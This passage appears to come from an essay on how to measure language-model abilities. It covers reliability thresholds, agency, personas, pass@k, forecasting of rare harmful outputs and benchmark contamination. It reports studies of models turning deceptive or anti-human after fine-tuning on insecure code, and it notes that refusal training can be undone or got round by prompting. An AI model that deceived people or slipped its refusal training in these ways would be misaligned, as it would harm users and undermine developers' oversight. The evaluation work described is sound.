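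Testers have no formula for how high to set δ. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful outputs, such as hate speech, a single occurrence may be a concern. The choice also depends on whether the user can recognise a success. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts at an exploit work. Someone who can test each program by running it has about a 98% chance of finding at least one that works in 200 attempts, since 1 − 0.98^200 is roughly 0.98. A patient given 200 different diagnoses, four of them right, has no such way to pick out the right ones. UNIFORM would be useless to both, because no realistic number of runs makes up for odds of one in 10^100.

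A reliability threshold δ cannot replace the condition about attempts. On a test where nine answers in ten are "yes", a program that always prints "yes" scores 90%. That is well above most choices of δ, so the program counts as reliable even though it has no ability to answer the questions.

### Abilities without a will

Philosophers of action often explain trying as an exercise of the will, and a language model may not have a will. If an ability is a power that connects an agent with an action, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's taxonomy, then a model that is not an agent has no abilities, only dispositions like the fragility of a glass.

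Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), sharpens this worry. Philosophers usually ask whether a movement was something a person did or something that happened to her. She may raise her hand to greet a friend, or her hand may rise because a magnetic pulse has stimulated her brain. The question assumes that she is an agent. Whether artificial systems are agents is disputed, so Wong argues that we have to ask whether a system can act before we ask whether a particular output was its action. To a sceptic, "the model wrote an exploit" may be only a manner of speaking, like "the detergent cleaned the stain".

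Harding and Sharadin leave the matter open. They call models non-agents for convenience and point out, with examples from Kittle, that people routinely ascribe abilities to non-agents. This is enough for most practical purposes. A strict philosopher may prefer to say that a model is disposed to produce working exploits when someone prompts it in certain ways, but a security team would need the same tests to establish that disposition and would have the same reasons to worry about it.

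Even so, their definition needs outputs to be directed at something, so it is fair to ask how much agency this involves. Probably very little. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, treats agency as a profile with five dimensions, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

| Dimension | What it involves | How language models fare |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Aiming for certain states in many situations | At least the minimal form, because ascribing a goal helps to predict them |
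| Autonomy | Starting to act without outside intervention, and learning instead of relying on built-in knowledge | ChatGPT does nothing until somebody sends a prompt |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without somebody else's help | None if the model only produces text |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over time | Needs a learned sensitivity to what is useful for later goals |
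| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Needs beliefs and, on the usual view, the capacity to reflect on one's reasons |

An attempt, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, seems to need only the minimal form of goal-directedness, and perhaps not even that. Dung denies that a pocket calculator has goals, because it doesn't continuously seek out or maintain any state. Yet a calculator can add, and its outputs depend on the sum in the way the definition requires. A scaffold can also raise a model's score on one dimension, since access to a command line lets the model change files and send messages without a person carrying out its suggestions.

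Others also defend modest ways of describing models in mental terms. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that we may sometimes ascribe beliefs and desires to models in an undemanding sense, as long as we don't assume that these states are equivalent to ours. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, think that a difference of kind separates agents from systems that merely resemble them. An agent is something that things can be up to. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, on the ways it can respond, and on its environment, and its actions alter all of these in turn. They concluded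 that the language models of the time were not yet agents, though adding an agent architecture and specialised tools might make one. If they are right, we should be careful about trusting a model to decide things for itself. A model could still be very good at work that somebody else chose for it.

It is harder to say what goal an output serves. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, whether he was in Rome that day, and which town an admirer should visit to see the wedding's location. The replies fitted a belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, although in another trial the model answered Paris. Frankish is willing to ascribe that belief to the model, and millions of others, in a sense that requires only that they predict its responses well. But he ascribes just one basic desire to it, to play what he calls the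 chat game by giving replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. A model has no needs that informing or warning anybody would serve. On this view, a correct sum, a phishing email and a polite refusal are all moves in the chat game. Dung suggests that the goal is accurate text prediction, but Frankish considers that interpretation much less useful for predicting a chatbot's answers.

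This seems to be a problem for a definition that requires outputs to be directed at particular tasks. Frankish mostly answers it himself, because he allows a model to have further desires that serve its main one. It can add to play the chat game well, just as a chess program can try to capture a queen to play chess. A tester usually wants to know whether a model was adding or copying, and it could do either while playing the chat game.

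The difficulty is more serious for tasks such as deceiving, where a person's intention seems to be part of the act. A tester can define success as producing a false belief in the reader, and check whether the model changes its text when the reader's existing beliefs change. This test would detect a dangerous ability, but it would not show that the model deceives people in the full sense that a liar does.

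Behaviour may not be enough to choose between explanations of a model's output, and Harding and Sharadin expect that testers will sometimes have to look at the model's internal workings. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues for studying behaviour first, because research on internal mechanisms runs into trouble when it neglects the conditions in which a system operates. The two positions can be combined. A pattern inside a model may help testers choose between two explanations, but only after someone has established how that pattern relates to the model's behaviour in realistic conditions.

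### The weights, the product and the scaffolded system

The question of what a model can do is less clear than the same question about a person, because the model's name may refer to the weights, the product that a company sells, or a larger system with tools and memory. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with the mathematical function that its architecture and weights define. They count everything else as background conditions, including the sampling settings, the system prompt, the filters and even the program that divides text into tokens.

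Harding and Sharadin regard the line between a model and its background as a convention, and they offer a principle for choosing where to draw it. It makes sense to treat a feature as part of the model if testers hold it fixed in every evaluation, and as background if they vary it. Testers vary prompts and sampling settings all the time, so these are background. However, the principle gives different results for different people. A customer who can reach Fable 5.1 only through Anthropic's website never sees it without its filters, so for her the filters are effectively part of the model. Harding and Sharadin also allow that a scaffold which links many model calls in complicated ways may amount to a new model.

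Filters are a good test of the account. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that blocks every output of some harmful kind. The model and filter together cannot produce such outputs, but the model keeps its general ability to do so. It lacks only the specific ability to use that general ability in that deployment. Philosophers would say the filter masks the ability, as wrapping masks the fragility of a crystal glass. Real filters sometimes fail, so a user of a filtered product may still have some chance of getting a harmful output.

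A deployment can also give a model a specific ability when it lacks the general one. An auction house could employ a man who cannot recognise a forgery if it only ever handled vases whose status he had memorised. A model that has memorised the answers to every question its users will ask can serve them just as well, but its owner should not expect it to answer new ones correctly.

Fable's filter usually hands a flagged conversation to another model, Opus 4.8, whereas the packing around a glass doesn't replace the glass. Philosophers have considered this sort of change when asking what we are talking to when we talk to a chatbot. Chalmers answers that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not the abstract model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain why the model and the hardware look like weak candidates. The abstract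 model does not change during a conversation, and it behaves quite differently in different ones. One conversation may pass between servers in several states, while a single chip handles many conversations at once.

Chalmers therefore holds that the same entity survives a change of model. Beckmann and Butlin disagree because of how models process text. At each token, a model stores numbers that later steps draw on and that only that model can use. A replacement has to reprocess the transcript and compute its own. In their example, Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and a pattern standing for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line. If a second model took over after "His hunger", it would receive those two words but not the plan to end with "rabbit", and might finish the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation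 that changes models partway through has involved two successive minds, if it has involved any.

Whatever the truth about minds, anyone assessing abilities should treat Fable and Opus 4.8 separately. Suppose Opus 4.8 attempts an exploit and fails during a Fable session, and the transcript does not record that Opus 4.8 made the attempt. A reader who treats the conversation as one continuous subject will wrongly attribute the failure to Fable's weights.

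### Refusals and aversions

One common form of refusal training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training rewards the first model for outputs that the second one scores highly. After such training, models produce hate speech in far fewer situations. Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think that the ability to produce it usually survives. The training involves very few updates compared with the earlier training, the usual methods penalise large departures from the original model's behaviour, a little further training undoes the effect, and the right prompt can get round it.

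One explanation is that the training changes how often a model attempts a task but not its success rate per attempt. Suppose that before its refusal training, the phishing model attempted 900 of the same thousand requests and wrote 810 convincing emails. Its success rate per attempt was then 90%, the same as it is now. This comparison is fair only if the two sets of attempts are similarly difficult. If training makes the model turn down ambitious requests and accept mild ones, we may learn little from the 50 emails it still writes about how well it would have handled the other 950 requests.

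A trained refusal is in many ways like the man's aversion to red sweets in Lehrer's example. This likeness becomes a problem if we imagine refusal training that works perfectly, so that no prompt ever gets the model to attempt the task. Harding and Sharadin admit that we would then want to say the model had lost the ability. But it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried.

They wonder whether that last claim has any definite meaning. We can imagine the man overcoming his horror and reaching for the sweet, because there is more to him than what he does. But they define a model's attempt as just a certain kind of output. If no input leads to that kind of output, it is unclear what it would mean for the model to try.

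The act conditional analysis can avoid this problem because it counts only actions that are practically available. Harding and Sharadin propose measuring an action's availability to a language model by the total probability of the outputs that would count as performing it. The perfect refuser gives attempts almost no probability under any prompt, so it lacks the ability, as we wanted.

This lets a tester estimate availability, which most accounts of human ability do not. It also raises again the question of where to set the threshold. Suppose a model attempts a forbidden task in 0.01% of its runs, the same chance that Kasumi had of getting the call about her car. In a single conversation, the task is about as far out of reach as the car was for her. But someone who runs the model 100,000 times can expect about ten attempts. The trained model is the same in both cases, so whether the action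 is available depends on how many times someone is prepared to run it.

### Fine-tuning and the same model

If Claire gets over her grief and speaks French again, she is clearly the same woman who could not bring herself to speak it before. It is less clear whether a model remains the same model after it changes. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights, so they hold that even slight fine-tuning produces a second model. They see no difference in kind between adjusting an old model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. So if a tester fine-tunes a model that refuses to write malware and the second model writes it fluently, that is direct evidence only about the second model. In their view, it is also indirect evidence about the original if the fine-tuning took very little computation.

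Everyday talk is looser than this. People spoke of GPT-4 as one model through several updates, and hardly anyone would rename a model because a single weight had changed. A person's brain also changes whenever she learns something, but we count her as the same person, partly because her memories, beliefs and character carry over. Most of what a model has learned also carries over when somebody fine-tunes it lightly.

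However, a strict rule has the great advantage of separating what a model can do from what it could learn to do. Lewis could not speak Finnish, although he could presumably have taken lessons. If we treated every later version as the same model, we would have to decide which of the things anyone might train it to do already counted as its abilities.

A developer who is about to publish a model's weights has to ask what a person with those weights and a modest budget could achieve. Other people will be able to fine-tune the model, so a dangerous skill that takes an afternoon to add is almost as serious as one it already has. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it, and this danger falls under the second.

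The boundary between one model and the next is less sharp than the rule suggests. Beckmann and Butlin point out that some fine-tuning has the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state each time it processes a token. Researchers can also add those numbers from outside without changing the weights, which is called steering, and the outputs can be identical. Under the strict rule, the fine-tuning creates a new model, while steering may only change the conditions under which the old one runs. A claim about ability is hard to take seriously if it depends on which procedure the tester used, so it is better to report exactly what the tester changed and by how much.

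### The assistant's habits and the network's abilities

A person stays the same person whichever language she uses, but a language model can answer as a patient teacher in one conversation and as a Shakespearean villain in another. Beckmann and Butlin describe two explanations. The earlier one treats the network as a simulator that can play an enormous range of characters, none of them privileged. The more recent one, the persona selection model, starts from the fact that text is easier to predict if you know what sort of character is writing it. Models therefore learn to work out which character suits the context and to continue accordingly. Later training makes the model favour one character, the helpful assistant, though it can still play the others. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable, recurring profile of dispositions that we can interpret as a character with fairly coherent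 beliefs and values.

The best evidence that other personas survive was found by accident. A researcher who had fine-tuned a model to write insecure code asked it about its values, and its answers described it as misaligned, with aims contrary to those its developers wanted. In the follow-up study, models tuned on such code gave anti-human, violent or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming, while models tuned on secure code did not. Beckmann and Butlin argue that examples of bad code could not plausibly have taught a model what a villain would say about medicine, politics or dinner guests. The network must already have been able to produce those answers, and the tuning made them more likely.

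Other experiments support this explanation. Several groups have found directions in a model's internal numbers that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. Shifting the numbers along one of these directions makes the model show more of the trait, and shifting them the opposite way suppresses it. This works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in the late ones, as we would expect if the shift selects a character before the model has computed its answer.

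"The model never writes phishing emails" and "the model can write phishing emails" can both be true if the first describes the assistant and the second describes the network. Anyone who infers an inability from the habit is then using evidence about the assistant to draw a conclusion about the network. It would be the same mistake to watch Claire play an Englishwoman on stage every night and conclude that she knows no French.

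The comparison with an actor has limits, because an actor keeps her own opinions while she plays a part, whereas a model may have no preferences or beliefs that stay the same across characters. Beckmann and Butlin report work on an internal signal for how much a model likes a task. When the model is the default assistant, the signal is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When it adopts an evil persona, the signal becomes strong for phishing. Another study found that a signal for whether a statement is true also depends on which character the model is playing.

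That makes it risky to speak of abilities hidden behind a persona. Suppose a prompt makes a model play a confused beginner, and the model writes a program that doesn't run. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, this need not be a failed attempt at programming, because the best explanation may be that the output is directed at portraying a beginner. The weights still have the ability if a different prompt produces a working program. But that doesn't justify saying that an expert programmer was present throughout the first conversation and holding back.

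Some philosophers may want to say that personas have abilities of their own. Beckmann and Butlin think that a persona, either within one conversation or across all of a model's conversations, is a serious candidate for the individual we deal with. If the assistant is such an individual, it could lack an ability that another character with the same weights has. The idea works best if personas have clear boundaries, and the evidence on that is mixed. One study had three open models play 275 characters and compared the resulting internal states. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation in the first model, eight in the second and nineteen in the third. In all three, the main dimension ran from roles typical of the assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to figures such as ghosts and demons. The study did not compare the characters' skills, so it doesn't show how much the abilities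 of two characters from one network can differ.

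## What a record of ordinary use shows

A record of ordinary use covers how one product, under one set of instructions, answered the questions its users happened to ask. Suppose a bank has used a language model as its help-desk assistant for a year. In 200,000 logged conversations, the assistant never wrote a working computer program. The bank now wants to know whether the model can program.

### One record, several explanations

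At least four explanations fit a year without a working program. The model may be unable to program. Customers may never have asked for a program, since few people want one from a bank. The assistant may have refused because its system prompt restricts it to banking. Or customers may have asked badly, for instance by requesting a fix to a spreadsheet macro without pasting in the macro. The lack of a working program gives no reason to prefer one of these explanations, so someone has to read the conversations or run a test.

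| Explanation | What the conversations would contain | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | Clear requests, followed by programs that don't run | Clear requests in many forms, with safeguards off, still fail |
| Nobody asked | No requests for programs | Asking for some |
| The assistant refuses | Requests followed by refusals | Running the same weights without the restriction |
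| Customers asked badly | Vague requests, followed by faulty programs or questions | Setting the same tasks with full instructions and examples |

More than one explanation may be true. If the bank lifts the restriction and the model writes a faulty program, refusal was not the only obstacle, but the bank still has to try clearer instructions before concluding that the model can't write a working one. Earlier failures may also explain a shortage of requests, because a customer who gets a useless program in January is unlikely to ask for another in February.

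Suppose a search of 200,000 logged conversations finds 300 in which the assistant wrote a program, and none of the programs ran. Only those 300 are direct evidence of how well the model programs when it tries. The other 199,700 are evidence of what customers ask for and when the assistant refuses.

### How much a run of failures rules out

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the success rate, with 95% confidence:

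p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 failures in a row, the upper bound on a model's success rate is 1%, because a model with a higher rate would fail that many times in a row less than 5% of the time. Lower rates remain quite possible. A model that succeeded on 0.5% of attempts would fail 300 times in a row 22% of the time.

Using all 200,000 conversations as n would give a bound of 0.0015%. This is a sound estimate of how often next year's conversations will contain a working program if customers and safeguards stay the same, but reading it as the model's success rate at programming would be a serious mistake.

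The approximation 3/n fails for very small samples, which need the exact formula. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on analytical work, the model GLM-5.3-Flash tried each of 18 tasks in one group three times and never succeeded. By the exact formula, three failures on any one of those tasks are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. The 54 failures together are much stronger evidence that the model does badly on the group as a whole.

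The bound also applies only to the conditions that the tester sampled. The bank's 300 attempts all used customers' wording, under one system prompt and one group of settings. At a temperature of zero they might hardly count as separate attempts, because the model gives the same answer every time it gets the same prompt, so 300 runs of one prompt amount to one observation. A comment on the forum post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* describes how this misled critics of GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. An unlucky prompt returns the same mistake every time, even if sampling several answers and picking the most probable would nearly always give the right one.

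Wording can matter just as much when sampling is random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had one model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models under test. One request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, would give a harmful answer to it about once in eight million tries, but 28% of the time when asked for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances. This was the worst of the 25 rewordings, so most would have changed the rate less. Still, a tester who tried the original request 300 times would almost certainly see no harmful answer and could correctly put the rate for that wording below 1%, but that bound would not apply to the reworded request.

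### One success in several tries, and success every time

A success rate below 1% can still matter to someone who tries often. The chance of at least one success in k independent tries, which researchers call pass@k, is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.01 and k = 100, it is 63%.

Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. Simply putting the observed success rate into the formula gives too low an answer on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on the programming model Codex, supplies an estimator without this bias. For n runs with c successes, it is

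1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose a model succeeds in two of 20 runs, and we want its chance of at least one success in five tries. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 runs, and 8,568 of them include no success, so the estimate is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 0.45. The cruder method gives 0.41. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that the runs must be independent answers to the same prompt, and that n should be reasonably large compared with k.

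When no run succeeds, this estimator gives zero for every k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the true chance may not be zero, and the earlier bound shows how far above zero it could be. Twenty failures in twenty runs are compatible with a success rate of nearly 14%, and at that rate five tries would include a success more often than not. The paper also cautions that pass@k is not an upper bound on performance after further training, which is relevant to the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds to a model.

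A user who needs a job done properly every time wants a different figure, the chance that all k tries succeed. This is p^k, which falls quickly as k grows. An assistant that handles 90% of cases correctly has a 43% chance of handling eight in a row correctly. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced this measure as pass^k and estimates it with C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Models can rank very differently depending on how success is counted. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each model 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of them, the best result of any model, but its estimated chance of succeeding all 20 times averaged only 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest estimated chance of succeeding all 20 times, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single tries, at 58.31%, and second on succeeding all 20 times, at 46.89%.

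Astra's results also show why nobody should put an average success rate into p^k. If Astra had a 58.31% chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times running about twice in 100,000 cases. The actual figure is much higher because its successes are concentrated. It must be almost perfectly reliable on nearly half the tasks and poor on many of the rest. A buyer therefore can't judge from the average whether Astra is dependable enough, because that depends on which group of tasks the buyer's work resembles.

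Pass^k, measured on tasks like the users' own, is therefore the right measure for a claim that a system is ready for users. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), which covers the maintenance of industrial equipment, prefers it because operators need consistent behaviour and cannot keep retrying. For a claim that a system might do something dangerous, the chance that it does so even once matters more, because the harm can be permanent even if it is rare, as when an agent deletes a customer's records once in a thousand jobs.

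Rare successes are useful only to someone who can recognise them, and the patient with 200 diagnoses could not. *τ-bench* recommends pass@k for work such as programming, where automatic tests can pick out the code that runs. But when the agent deletes records, the harm happens whether or not anybody recognises it.

Testers need to recognise successes too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) favours *τ-bench* partly because a program can score it objectively by checking the final state of a database against the correct one. Angell and colleagues had to use another model as the judge. They gave five models 313 harmful requests and compared one answer per request, chosen at a temperature of zero, with 10,000 sampled answers. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

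These numbers are very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If it wrongly labeled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, even a perfectly safe model would appear to give a harmful answer to about 63% of requests. But if the judge errs equally often on both models, Olmo's lower figure implies that false alarms can explain at most 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points, so most of the increase is probably real.

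### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A developer can test a model on thousands of queries before release, but users may send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how the model will behave at that larger scale. Counting failures doesn't distinguish between two queries that were both refused, even if one would draw a harmful answer once in 100 samples and the other once in a billion. Their method uses this rate, which they call a query's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases.

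The method first turns each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extending the line gives the score that one query in 100,000 should exceed.

We can simplify this by using two points instead of ten. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.06% (a score of −2) and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1.1% (a score of −1.5). Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds 0.5 to the highest score, so one query in 100,000 should score above −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 19%. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore draw a harmful answer about one time in five, even though the worst query in the test almost always drew a refusal.

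Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence that gave a key fact. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

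If forecasts can be off by a factor of ten, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. For a developer whose test produced no failures, such a forecast is still much better than assuming there will be none. Small risks also add up over many queries. If query i has elicitation probability p_i, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − Π(1 − p_i), where the product runs over all the queries. Jones and colleagues found that this chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

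They also describe the limits of their tests. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, which is far short of billions of queries. They assumed that queries after release would be the same kind as those in the test, though attackers adapt and users find new uses. A line fitted to ten points also depends heavily on which queries the test happened to include.

Later work suggests that these limits matter in practice. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real prompts labeled as toxic in a collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models.

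Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the forecast depends on the line staying straight well beyond the test data, and on the test including the kinds of query that will score highest after release. They built an artificial example in which a model must keep a password secret and specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contains no such attack, but a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. The line then fits the ordinary prompts well but greatly underestimates the worst one. Jones and colleagues generated their queries for each substance from a single instruction, so those queries were probably more alike than real prompts are, which may be why their forecasts did better.

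Schwarzer and Niekum reduce the forecast's error by fine-tuning the model until the forecast fits it. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60. The method could help a developer who is willing to change the model, but the better forecast then describes the changed model rather than the original.

Angell and colleagues address a different weakness, the use of one fixed sentence to stand for every possible harmful answer. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers by adding numbers to its internal state, then sample from the copy. To correct for the steering, they count each harmful answer x as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the original model and q(x) its probability under the copy. Suppose 50 of 500 samples from the copy are harmful, and each is a thousand times more probable from the copy than from the original. Each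 then counts as 1/1,000, so the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. A tester sampling from the original would need about 10,000 tries to expect one harmful answer.

This method requires access to the weights, so an outsider with access only to the product cannot use it. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen requests, with good results. However, they split the 25 rewordings of each request at random between the test and the simulated deployment, so the test included other rewordings of nearly every unseen request. That is an easier problem than predicting what new users will ask.

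### Gwern's maxim

Early users of GPT-3 often disagreed about what its failures meant. In *GPT 3*, a 2020 web page about his experiments with the model, the writer Gwern Branwen used the heading "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". He also tweeted this maxim, and a comment of 18 July 2020 in the MetaFilter discussion *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* quotes the tweet. The maxim resembles Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs in a program but never their absence.

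Branwen reasoned that a poor prompt, too few examples or bad sampling settings can make a model fail at something it can do. He compared this to giving an IQ test to a child who dislikes the psychologist and can easily score low on purpose, but is very unlikely to score high by accident. He also had good evidence. On a benchmark about the meanings of words in context, GPT-3 at first scored below chance, and better prompts raised its score above 70%. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis collected failures through AI Dungeon, a text game built on a modified GPT-3. Douglas Summers-Stay put the same questions to GPT-3 itself, and it solved half of them.

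The maxim is a sound warning against hasty claims of inability, but taken literally it is too strong about both presence and absence. One correct sample does not prove knowledge, because even UNIFORM, the program that picks tokens at random, would eventually produce one. Success with a clever prompt can also mislead. GPT-3 tended to answer nonsense questions as if they made sense, and one user seemed to have fixed this with a prompt that had it reply "Yo be real" to nonsense. When Davis tried a version of the prompt on more questions, GPT-3 also replied "Yo be real" to some meaningful ones and "I don't know" to several easy ones.

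Sampling can't prove that a system lacks an ability, but it can provide strong evidence. Three hundred failures put the success rate below 1% under the conditions of the test. Failures across many sensible prompts make inability more probable, and a Bayesian calculation can estimate by how much. Branwen wrote that the question is "whether any prompt works", but that standard is too loose unless it excludes prompts that contain the answer.

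One of his own experiments shows that a tester can learn more from the probabilities a model assigns to answers than from counting its failures. He gave GPT-3 a parity task, in which it had to decide whether a string of digits contained an odd or an even number of ones, and looked at the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. They stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many worked examples he added, and he concluded that the model was learning nothing from them. If the model had favoured the right answers even slightly, say by 55 to 45, the probabilities would have shown it at once, whereas a tester counting sampled answers would have needed several hundred. His result covers only the kind of prompt he used, and a prompt that made the model work through the digits one at a time might have succeeded.

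## Checking whether successes and failures are what they seem

Counting successes and failures is useful only if they have been sorted correctly. A model can give a right answer without having the ability under test, and a faulty grader can reject a right answer. Both problems are common enough in current tests to change conclusions about the leading models.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

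Luck is the easiest false success to rule out, because lucky guesses are less likely to continue as the number of questions grows, but a shortcut keeps working as long as the questions share the feature it depends on. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues studied how BERT, an early language model from Google, decided whether one sentence guarantees the truth of another. BERT scored highly on the standard tests. They found that three simple rules about sentence structure could explain most of this success. One rule was to accept any conclusion that shares enough words with the premise. This gives the right answer for "The lawyer and the judge arrived" and "The judge arrived", but the wrong answer for "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". BERT did worse on examples the researchers wrote to make these rules fail.

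Models can also memorise answers. In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a public collection of paired quantities in which one influences the other, such as altitude and temperature. They found that GPT-4 had largely memorised the collection. A common check is to give a model the start of an entry and see whether it completes the rest word for word. GPT-4's score on these pairs is therefore poor evidence that it can tell causes from effects, though it may be able to. Pairs from outside the collection would be a better test.

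Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes between training on the test questions themselves and training on many others of the same type. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems of one type may have to reason through a fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may answer the next by following a familiar pattern. Training on similar questions is less clearly a fault in the test than training on the exact ones, since people also learn arithmetic by practice. It matters mainly when someone claims that the model can solve problems unlike the ones it practised on.

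### Memorised repairs

Contamination affects current models too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a programming test with 500 tasks from public Python projects. In each task, the model gets a description of a problem and the project's code from before the repair, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about these tasks. GPT-5 could see the original repairs and had 15 turns to vary its approach. For each strong case of recall, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

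All three models had memorised at least some of the material. When a prompt gave GPT-5.2 a task number and a fragment about skipping a database query if the username is missing, the model reproduced the original repair. That repair also skips the query if the password is missing, which the prompt did not mention. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini reproduced parts of a problem description and its repair from a task number alone.

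These examples are strong evidence that the models saw some of the tasks in training, but they don't show how much of any model's score came from memory. A model may recite a fix under persistent questioning and still be able to work it out on its own. OpenAI did find evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen.

Contamination is hard to measure. Reddy M (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, examined 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A search for matching text flagged 13.8% of the questions as contaminated. When six models had to supply a hidden word or answer option, 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorisation. These figures differ so much that neither deserves much trust. A text search can miss paraphrases, and a model with enough knowledge of the subject can often fill in a missing word even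 if the question wasn't in its training data.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a method called CoDeC, which does not ask the model to recite anything. For each test item x, it calculates

Δ(x) = (confidence in x with other examples in the prompt) − (confidence in x without them).

Extra examples usually make a model more confident about unseen material, so Δ, the change in confidence, is positive. If the model has memorised the item, the examples tend to disrupt its recall and Δ is negative. The contamination score is the share of items with a negative Δ. The method needs the model's token probabilities, so an outsider cannot use it on a product that returns only text.

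### Changing the task and changing the wording

A tester who cannot see the training data can still change the questions. Harding and Sharadin use such changes to check whether an output is an attempt, meaning that its being directed at the task is the best explanation of it. Under their behavioural test, an output is an attempt if it meets two conditions:

- The output changes when the tester changes the task, for example from 23 + 34 to 24 + 34.
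- The output stays the same when the tester changes only the wording, for example from "What is 23 + 34?" to "What is the sum of 23 and 34?"

The model that was told to answer 57 to everything fails the first condition. A model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 might happen to answer 57, but the number will probably change if the tester writes "plus" instead of the plus sign, so the output fails the second condition. The tester can also check whether a model is just repeating the number in its instruction by changing that number to 61. If it is, the answer should change to 61.

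A wrong answer can pass the test. A model that answers 52 to 27 + 35 probably failed to carry the one. If it then answers 53 to 28 + 35, its answers are changing with the sums, and the 52 was a failed attempt at addition. Sampling can change an answer even when the prompt stays the same, so a careful tester runs each version several times and compares how often each answer appears.

*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) reviews results from both kinds of change. When testers replaced the questions in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, with new ones of the same kind, some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower, probably because they had relied partly on familiarity with the old questions. On MMLU, changing only the order of the answer options lowered accuracy by up to 13%. This result fits a mixture of knowledge and shortcuts better than it fits the paper's conclusion that models exploit superficial patterns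 instead of understanding the content. A model that relied only on the order of the options would have lost far more accuracy.

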